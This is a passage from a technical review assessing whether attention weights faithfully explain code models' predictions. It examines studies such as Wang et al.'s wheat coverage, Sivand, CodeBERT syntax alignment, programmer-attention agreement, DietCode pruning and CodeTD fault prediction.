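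One explanation could be that code2vec attends to paths rather than tokens. If a method has 20 leaves in its syntax tree and every pair of leaves forms a path, there are 190 paths, and the top tenth is 19. Each path has two ends, so 19 paths can touch every token in the method. Even 19 paths chosen at random would touch all of an eight-token wheat about a third of the time. In a method with 40 leaves, a random tenth of the paths would do so almost nine times in ten, because the number of paths grows with the square of the number of leaves. Any limit on path length would lower these figures, possibly by a lot. But if Wang and colleagues selected 10% of the paths and then counted the tokens on them, code2vec's coverage would be well above zero by chance alone. Attention would also have had an advantage over the other two methods if those ranked single tokens. The paper calls the selections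 "input tokens" and does not describe how path weights became token scores.

However, if the selection were by paths, the other end of the curve would be hard to explain. Nine tenths of all paths should touch almost every token, yet the selection still misses part of the wheat in 31% of code2vec programs.

The two ends are easiest to reconcile if some wheat tokens had no attention score, so that no selection could include them. These tokens may be punctuation. The shortest wheat in the verified set has two tokens, although Wang and colleagues report that wheat is often just the name of a single variable, so they presumably counted the semicolon after it. A semicolon is not normally a leaf of a syntax tree, so no path would end there and it would get no weight. This is guesswork, but it would also explain the clustered misses. If it is right, some of attention's shortfall comes from how tokens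 were matched to scores rather than from what the model attended to.

For CodeBERT, it is unclear which of the transformer's many sets of attention weights was used. The part of the system that writes the description adds more sets, which can change with every word. The preprint doesn't specify a layer, a head or a method of averaging over them, although the choice of layer made a large difference in the translation experiments. CodeBERT's 42% figure could therefore be typical of its attention, the best of many attempts, or an average in which uninformative heads obscure the informative ones.

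It's hard to know what the 38.2% for GGNN measures. A gated graph network passes messages along the edges of a program graph, and at each node it normally adds the incoming messages together without a softmax to weight them. Someone would have to add an attention layer, or treat some other quantity as attention, to have anything to rank, and the preprint mentions neither.

Full coverage also does not penalize attended features outside the wheat. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, eight of which are wheat, and the top half of the attention ranking contains all eight. The program counts as covered, though 42 of the 50 selected tokens are chaff. When two methods select equally many tokens, this does not change which one scores higher. But it matters to a developer who wants to know which of the shaded tokens to take seriously. Some of the attended chaff may be redundant cues that the model could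 have used instead, and some may be tokens that it did not use, but coverage does not distinguish between them.

### Which programs stand behind the figures

The 79,208 verified programs include 21,324 for code2vec, 18,105 for code2seq, 19,751 for seq-GNN and 20,028 for a model called "extreme". The breakdown leaves out GGNN and CodeBERT.

The paper's revision history largely explains the omission. Wang and colleagues revised it in July 2021 and July 2022. In 2021 it covered only code summarization models, which name a method from its body. It evaluated the same four models that appear in the breakdown, where "extreme" means the extreme summarizer. By July 2022 the paper covered models of code more broadly, and GGNN and CodeBERT had replaced code2seq and the extreme summarizer. The total of 79,208 and its breakdown did not change.

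For code2vec and seq-GNN this is harmless, and the identical coverage figures suggest that the results were carried over. For the two newer models, it is unknown how many programs were used or how their wheat was verified. Either the breakdown omits a second round of exhaustive search, or the coverage figures for GGNN and CodeBERT use wheat without that check. HuoYan's wheat was never too long in any program that the search did cover, so unverified wheat might serve nearly as well. But the earlier checks were on models that pick one name, so their results may not hold for CodeBERT, a transformer that writes whole descriptions.

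The documented evidence thus comes from the four 2021 models, which all perform the same task on Java methods. The figures for GGNN and CodeBERT (38% and 42% in the top tenth) look similar to those for the four models (35% to 53%), which is mildly reassuring, but they are weak evidence about transformers.

The final version of the paper appeared at the programming-languages conference OOPSLA in 2023. According to its abstract, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Sivand and counterfactual explanations all fail to capture wheat precisely. The abstract does not mention attention.

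### Attention and Sivand's shortened programs

The closest thing to an independent check comes from Sivand, the tool that keeps shortening a program as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Rabin and colleagues compared the shortened programs with attention in code2vec, code2seq and the transformer for finding misused variables.

They gave both sides the same number of tokens. If the shortened program contained $k$ distinct tokens, they took roughly the $k$ most attended tokens of the original program and computed

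$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_{\text{attn}} \cap T_{\text{dd}}|}{|T_{\text{dd}}|}$$

where $T_{\text{attn}}$ is the set of attended tokens and $T_{\text{dd}}$ the set of tokens that Sivand kept. With sets of equal size, every attended token outside the shortened program costs something, which repairs one defect of full coverage. For code2vec and code2seq they also said how they got from paths to tokens. They went down the list of paths, from the most attended, and collected the nodes on them until they had $k$ different ones.

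The overlap averaged 64% for code2vec, 73% for code2seq and 86% for the transformer. It varied widely between programs, from 21% to 93% for code2vec.

These figures also need to be compared with chance. If Sivand keeps a certain share of a program's tokens, the same number of tokens chosen at random will overlap with them by that share on average. For the two naming models, Sivand removed a little over 60% of the tokens it was allowed to remove, so the overlap expected by chance is nearly 40%, or somewhat more if some tokens were off limits. The overlap with attention is clearly higher than that for both models, though by much less than the percentages alone suggest.

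The transformer's 86% is harder to interpret. Its task is to point at a misused variable and at the variable that should replace it, so Sivand had to leave every occurrence of a variable in place. It kept very little else, so the shortened programs consist largely of variable names, whether or not the model relied on each of them. Any method that ranks variable names above brackets and keywords would score well, and we would expect attention to do this in a model whose every answer is a variable. In more than 550 of the 1,000 programs without a bug, the most attended tokens were exactly the ones Sivand kept. This could mean that attention found exactly what the model used, or equally that both sets were the list of variables. A comparison restricted to variable names would show which, but the paper doesn't report one or say which of the transformer's 48 encoder heads supplied the scores.

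Rabin and colleagues ran the comparison for the opposite purpose, to check Sivand against attention. They assumed that attention captures the important features, so a large overlap would show that Sivand keeps the right ones. One can instead use Sivand to check attention, as above, but the same overlap can't support both conclusions at once. Their summaries of the overlap also differ, since they call the shared tokens a large portion in the results section but say in their opening example that code2vec's attention correlates poorly with the essential tokens.

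Two groups with different definitions of what a model needs both found that attention picks out more than half of it but misses a good deal. For code2vec, the most attended tokens include 64% of what Sivand kept, and the most attended tenth of features includes 71% of the wheat. For code2seq, the figures are 73% and 59%. The Sivand and wheat figures are not directly comparable, because the selections differ in size, with Sivand's fragments making up more than a third of the program, and because Sivand does not check that its fragments are necessary.

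The code that Sivand identifies as essential can also depend on the size of the pieces it removes. In another of Rabin and colleagues' examples, code2vec correctly predicts the method name `main`. Removing whole nodes of the syntax tree leaves an empty method that takes an argument called `args`, while removing single characters leaves a fragment that contains a call to `Main`. A heat map that highlighted `args` would agree perfectly with the first result but poorly with the second.

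## What else is known about attention in code models?

Wang et al. and Rabin et al. compared attention with the code a model needed for its prediction. Most other studies of attention in code models compare it with something else, such as the program's syntax tree, the words programmers consider important, the model's performance after code is deleted, or whether generated code works. Some of these comparisons don't involve the model's output, so they can't show whether the attended tokens drive it.

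### Program structure

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) asked whether attention follows syntax in CodeBERT and in GraphCodeBERT, a variant that also learns from the flow of values between variables. They treated tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree as related. In the line "if exit_code is not None", for example, one head in the fifth layer strongly connects the related tokens "if", "exit_code", "not" and "None".

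For each head, they computed the share of large weights that fall on related tokens:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of weights above } \theta \text{ between related tokens}}{\text{number of weights above } \theta}$$

Researchers excluded pairs of tokens that are adjacent in the text and concluded that attention aligns strongly with the syntax of code.

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) objected to the usual threshold $\theta = 0.3$, which discards more than 99.5% of all weights. Because each token's weights sum to 1, a token can give a weight above 0.3 to at most three others, however many it is related to. $p$ is a precision, so it ignores the relations a head misses. Suppose a function has 1,000 related pairs and only 40 weights above 0.3, of which 32 fall on related pairs. The precision is 80%, but the recall, the share of related pairs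 that these weights capture, is 3.2%.

Anand and colleagues found this pattern of high precision and very low recall in 3,000 Python programs. They also noticed that the heads with the best precision often attend to the next token, which usually belongs to the same construct. That criticism applies less to Wan and colleagues, who left out neighbouring tokens, but the low recall is a problem for their conclusion too.

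Most heads balanced precision and recall best at a threshold of 0.05. Even at that threshold, the best head in each layer captured only 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the relations in which a value passes from one variable to another. The choice of threshold and head also changed which layers appeared to capture code structure best. Wan and colleagues found that the last two layers follow syntax best, whereas Anand and colleagues found that models like CodeBERT capture fewer relations in their deeper layers.

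The relations missing from the attention weights are mostly those between keywords or operators and identifiers. In one example from Anand and colleagues, `if` attends to `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable whose value the condition checks. To test this more generally, they counted the links they would have to add or delete to turn a head's attention into the program's syntax relations. Including the relations with identifiers raised this count by a factor of 1.5 to 2. They inferred that the attention weights do not contain these relations. But if each token is matched to itself in the comparison, a rise shows only that fewer than half of them are present, since each one present lowers the count by one and each one missing raises it by one.

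Anand and colleagues also inferred that the models cannot properly understand which path a program will take. This goes too far, because the vector at `is` may already carry information about `ignore` from an earlier layer, in which case `if` can get it from there. Their experiments with the last layer's vectors suggest that some of the information does arrive. From the vectors of a keyword and an identifier, they could recover the distance between the two in the syntax tree with 41% to 82% accuracy, depending on the model and the distance. Guessing among the five possible distances would give 20%.

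One group of researchers was surprised that larger models, with billions of parameters, captured fewer relations than small ones, even though the larger models do better on benchmarks. They suspect that the large models memorise code. Another possibility is that a head's resemblance to a syntax tree is a poor measure of how well a model handles code.

Neither study compared the weights with a prediction. A head could follow the syntax tree perfectly while a single variable name determined the output.

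### What programmers consider important

Paltenghi and Pradel (2021) compared the attention of models and programmers for code summarisation. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied code generation, in which a model writes a function from an English description. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 descriptions of Python tasks, on average about 7 words out of 30. The models were GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters.

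Kou and colleagues used "model attention" for any score of how much a word mattered to the model. Six of their twelve methods used attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, summed either while the model read the task description or while it wrote the code. Four used gradients. The other two, SHAP and BERT masking, changed the description and observed the effect. BERT masking is a variant of leave-one-out that replaces one word at a time with a word BERT considers likely in that place, has the model write the code again, and measures how much the code changes.

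The table compares each method's highest-ranked words with the words the programmers had marked. It gives F1 scores and Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), both averaged over the five open models. The gradient and attention figures use scores collected while the model wrote the code.

| Ranking by | F1, top 5 words | F1, top 10 | F1, top 20 | Alpha, top 5 words | Alpha, top 10 | Alpha, top 20 |
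|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer | 26.9% | 43.4% | 50.5% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Attention, last layer | 30.9% | 47.2% | 51.4% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Attention, all layers | 33.2% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gradient × input | 38.3% | 47.9% | 49.2% | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

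Kou and colleagues concluded that BERT masking comes closest to programmers. It has the highest F1 at every size, but its alpha is lower than the gradient method's for the top 10 and top 20 words. The top 20 results are not very informative, because 20 words make up most of an average description, so every method finds most of the marked words.

The averages also hide large differences between models. For CodeParrot, the last layer's attention while processing the description matched the programmers' top five words better than the other eleven methods did, with an F1 of 51.7%. For GPT-J, the same calculation gave an F1 of 7.8% and an alpha of −0.19, which is worse than chance. A developer who picked a layer because its highlights looked sensible for one model could not rely on that layer for another.

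Agreement with programmers also seems to have little to do with how good a model is. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks and CodeParrot only 3.6%, yet by BERT masking GPT-4 agreed with the programmers least, with an F1 of 30.0% for the top five words, against 44% to 47% for the other models. Kou and colleagues suggested that very large models may have developed a different way of reasoning from people. But by SHAP, GPT-4 agreed with the programmers slightly more than any other model, so its low score under BERT masking may come from the method and not from GPT-4.

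Agreement with people measures how plausible an explanation is. In one task, the description asked for a function to count the equal pairs in two lists, but the model CodeGen wrote one that returned only whether the lists were equal. BERT masking did not rank "count" among the important words. Any programmer would mark "count", so an explanation that highlighted it would score better in this study. But that explanation would be less faithful to the model, which apparently did not use the word.

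BERT masking has a claim to faithfulness because it tests how changing the description affects the generated code. Agreement with programmers doesn't strengthen that claim. The study contains both attention scores and masking scores for the same five models and over a thousand tasks. Comparing the two would have tested whether heavily attended words drive the generated code, but the paper compares each only with the programmers.

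Even plausibility depended on how the researchers measured it. An earlier version of the study, *Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?* (2023), covered 164 tasks and five models. In it, SHAP best matched the words programmers had marked, followed by BERT masking. Kou and colleagues also asked 22 students to rate highlighted descriptions of eight tasks for CodeGen. On a seven-point scale, the students gave SHAP 5.13 for matching their own attention, the gradient method 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. They also thought SHAP best explained the model's success or failure. But in the later version, CodeGen's top ten words by SHAP matched the programmers' words less well than its top ten by the gradient method, with F1 scores of 41.1% and 49.2%.

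Kou and colleagues then examined whether scores from BERT masking could explain the mistakes in 211 incorrect programs from CodeGen and GPT-4. They judged that the scores explained 57 of them (27%). In 25 of these 57, the model had ranked the right word highly but misinterpreted it. For example, when asked for the $n$-th Bell number, CodeGen ranked "bell" among the most important words but wrote a function for the factorial. In the other 32, or 15% of the total, the model seems to have missed a word. Without the same inspection of correct programs, it's hard to know how much a missed word explains, since models may often succeed without relying on every word a programmer would mark.

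Kou and colleagues suggest training models with a penalty for attention that differs from people's. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which aligning attention with people's improved code summarisation. Such training may well be useful, but it would make attention weights a worse test of what the model uses. The weights would look reasonable partly because of the penalty, and the model could still get its information by other routes.

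### Deleting little-attended code

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Code Is Healthy*, wanted to reduce the computation CodeBERT needs by removing code that it hardly attends to. For every token in more than 100,000 Java functions, they averaged the attention it received over all layers and heads, then averaged these values across the collection to get one score for each word. Among Java's keywords, `private` scored highest, at 0.0115, and `interface` lowest, at 0.0007. Method signatures received more attention than any other type of statement, and both loops and `case` statements received little.

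Zhang and colleagues inferred from this that CodeBERT learns the wording of code well but its structure poorly. Wan and colleagues had concluded from the same model's weights that it captures syntax. Both groups may have described the weights correctly, since Wan and colleagues looked at which tokens a head connects and Zhang and colleagues looked at how much attention a token receives. But we can't tell from the weights alone which conclusion about the model is right.

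Token position may explain part of the ranking. Words such as `private` and `public` usually open a Java method, and in Python the top keyword was `def`, which opens a function. Some of these keywords' weight may come from an attention sink near the start of the input, but averages of raw weights can't show whether it does.

Their tool, DietCode, shortens a function in two steps:

1. It selects the statements with the highest total score that fit into the target length plus a small margin. A statement's score depends on the average attention for its type.
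2. It deletes the lowest-scoring tokens from the lowest-scoring of these statements until the function has the target length.

Zhang and colleagues shortened all functions to about 60% of the maximum input length, then trained and tested CodeBERT on the shortened code for each task. In the search task, the model has to find the function that fits a description, and the score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct function. In the summary task, the model writes a description, which is scored by BLEU.

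| Code that remains | Search, Java | Search, Python | Summaries, Java | Summaries, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.74 | 0.84 | 18.95 | 19.04 |
| 60%, by attention | 0.71 | 0.81 | 17.29 | 17.08 |
| 60%, at random | 0.68 | 0.80 | 15.63 | 16.04 |
| 60%, most frequent tokens | 0.66 | 0.78 | 16.13 | 16.55 |

For Java, when DietCode removed the code with little attention, scores fell half as much as they did with random deletion, in both tasks. The advantage was smaller for Python. Results were similar for CodeT5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. This experiment measures how well the model performs after code is removed, which comparisons with syntax trees or programmers do not. It suggests that code with little attention is on average less useful than the rest, but still of some use, because every score fell when DietCode removed it.

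The experiment is weaker evidence on whether attention explains a given prediction, because Zhang and colleagues retrained the model after deleting the code. The new model could learn to rely on whatever remained, so a small drop in performance doesn't show that the original model had ignored the deleted tokens. If a method's name and its body both reveal what it does, a model trained on complete code might use the body, while a model trained on shortened code could use the name instead and perform nearly as well. To find out what the original model used, one would have to delete the tokens and run that model without further training, as Rabin and colleagues did with Sivand.

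DietCode also never uses the attention weights for the function it is shortening. It uses average scores for words and statement types, so `return` has the same score in every function. The success of these averages supports general claims, such as that method signatures are worth keeping. Heat maps are used for a different kind of claim, about which tokens mattered in one particular input.

It's also unclear how much of DietCode's advantage over random deletion comes from attention. Random deletion breaks up statements and names throughout the function, while DietCode first selects whole statements and nearly always keeps the signature, which contains the method's name. The name is probably the most useful part for search and summaries. A fairer comparison would have selected whole statements at random and always kept the signature.

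Another of their experiments on Java search supports the same conclusion. When they selected whole statements by attention and skipped the second step, the score at 60% was about 0.68, the same as for deleting tokens at random. When they skipped the first step and deleted the tokens with the least attention, the score fell much faster than with statement selection as the code got shorter. Deleting the least attended tokens comes closest in the paper to testing attention as an explanation, and at this length it was apparently no better than deleting tokens at random.

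### Telling working code from faulty code

Attention can also contain information about the output as a whole. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) used attention to predict whether generated code would pass its tests, without running the code. They suspected that a model often generates incorrect code when its attention shifts away from the prompt.

To measure this, they treated the tokens as points in a network and took 1 minus the attention weight as the distance between two tokens. One of their features is roughly the smallest total distance needed to link every generated token to the prompt, directly or through other generated tokens, divided by the number of generated tokens. Suppose a model has generated two tokens. The first puts a weight of 0.7 on a word in the prompt. The second puts at most 0.1 on any word in the prompt but 0.6 on the first generated token. The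 shortest links have distances of 0.3 and 0.4, so the feature is 0.35. If the first token's largest weight on the prompt were only 0.2, the distances would be 0.8 and 0.4, and the feature would rise to 0.6.

A high value therefore means a weak connection to the prompt. Voronkova and colleagues also write at one point that a low value indicates detachment, which contradicts their formula. This doesn't affect the results, because a classifier learns from examples which values go with faulty code. Other features describe loops in the network and the weight that tokens put on themselves. The researchers computed the features for every head in every layer and trained a classifier on programs they had labelled by running tests. They evaluated it only on programming problems that were not in its training data.

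Each method's score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 50%. For programs by StarCoder2-7B, CodeTD scored 82.5% on the benchmark HumanEval, 81.4% on MBPP and 83.7% on BigCodeBench. The length of the generated program alone gave 59% to 62%, and the model's average confidence in its own tokens gave 62% to 79%. The best competing method, which also uses attention but summarises it differently, scored 80.6%, 79.3% and 85.3% on the same benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, CodeTD scored lower for programs by the four other models of about 7 billion parameters, between 68% and 75%.

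Some of this success could come from recognising difficult problems, since longer task descriptions tend to lead to more errors. To rule this out, Voronkova and colleagues also had the classifier choose among several programs for the same problem. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 39.1% with a random choice to 56.7%. For Magicoder, which already solved 72.5%, it rose by less than two points, well within the variation between test runs. So for most of the models, attention contains information about the individual program.

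But that doesn't mean the attended tokens explain the program. A classifier can use any pattern that tends to accompany errors, even if the pattern doesn't cause them, just as a doctor can use a fever to detect an infection. The classifier also combines features from many heads, so the pattern it uses is far from what someone would see in a heat map. Voronkova and colleagues could discard 95% of the features without a significant loss, but they needed the labelled programs to find which 5% to keep.

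The relation between the features and errors is not very stable either. Depending on the model, a classifier scored between 68% and 74% when trained on HumanEval and tested on MBPP, and between 57% and 80% when trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. If low attention to the prompt were simply what makes code fail, we would expect a classifier to transfer better between two sets of short Python problems.

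The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which one model wrote the code and another read it. CodeTD still worked with the second model's attention. Magicoder's attention was the most useful for code from most of the models, even compared with the attention of a model about five times its size. Magicoder's attention cannot have driven a different model's output. In these cases at least, the weights must reflect something about how well the code fits the prompt, which a capable model can detect whichever model wrote the code.

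CodeTD gives a verdict on the whole program and cannot locate the bug. Researchers could use programs with known bugs to check whether a model that detects faulty code attends to the faulty lines, but this would not establish whether attention explains the model's output, because the position of a bug shows only what the model should have used. A detector might label a function as faulty because it is long, and attention that gave little weight to the faulty line would then be the more faithful explanation.
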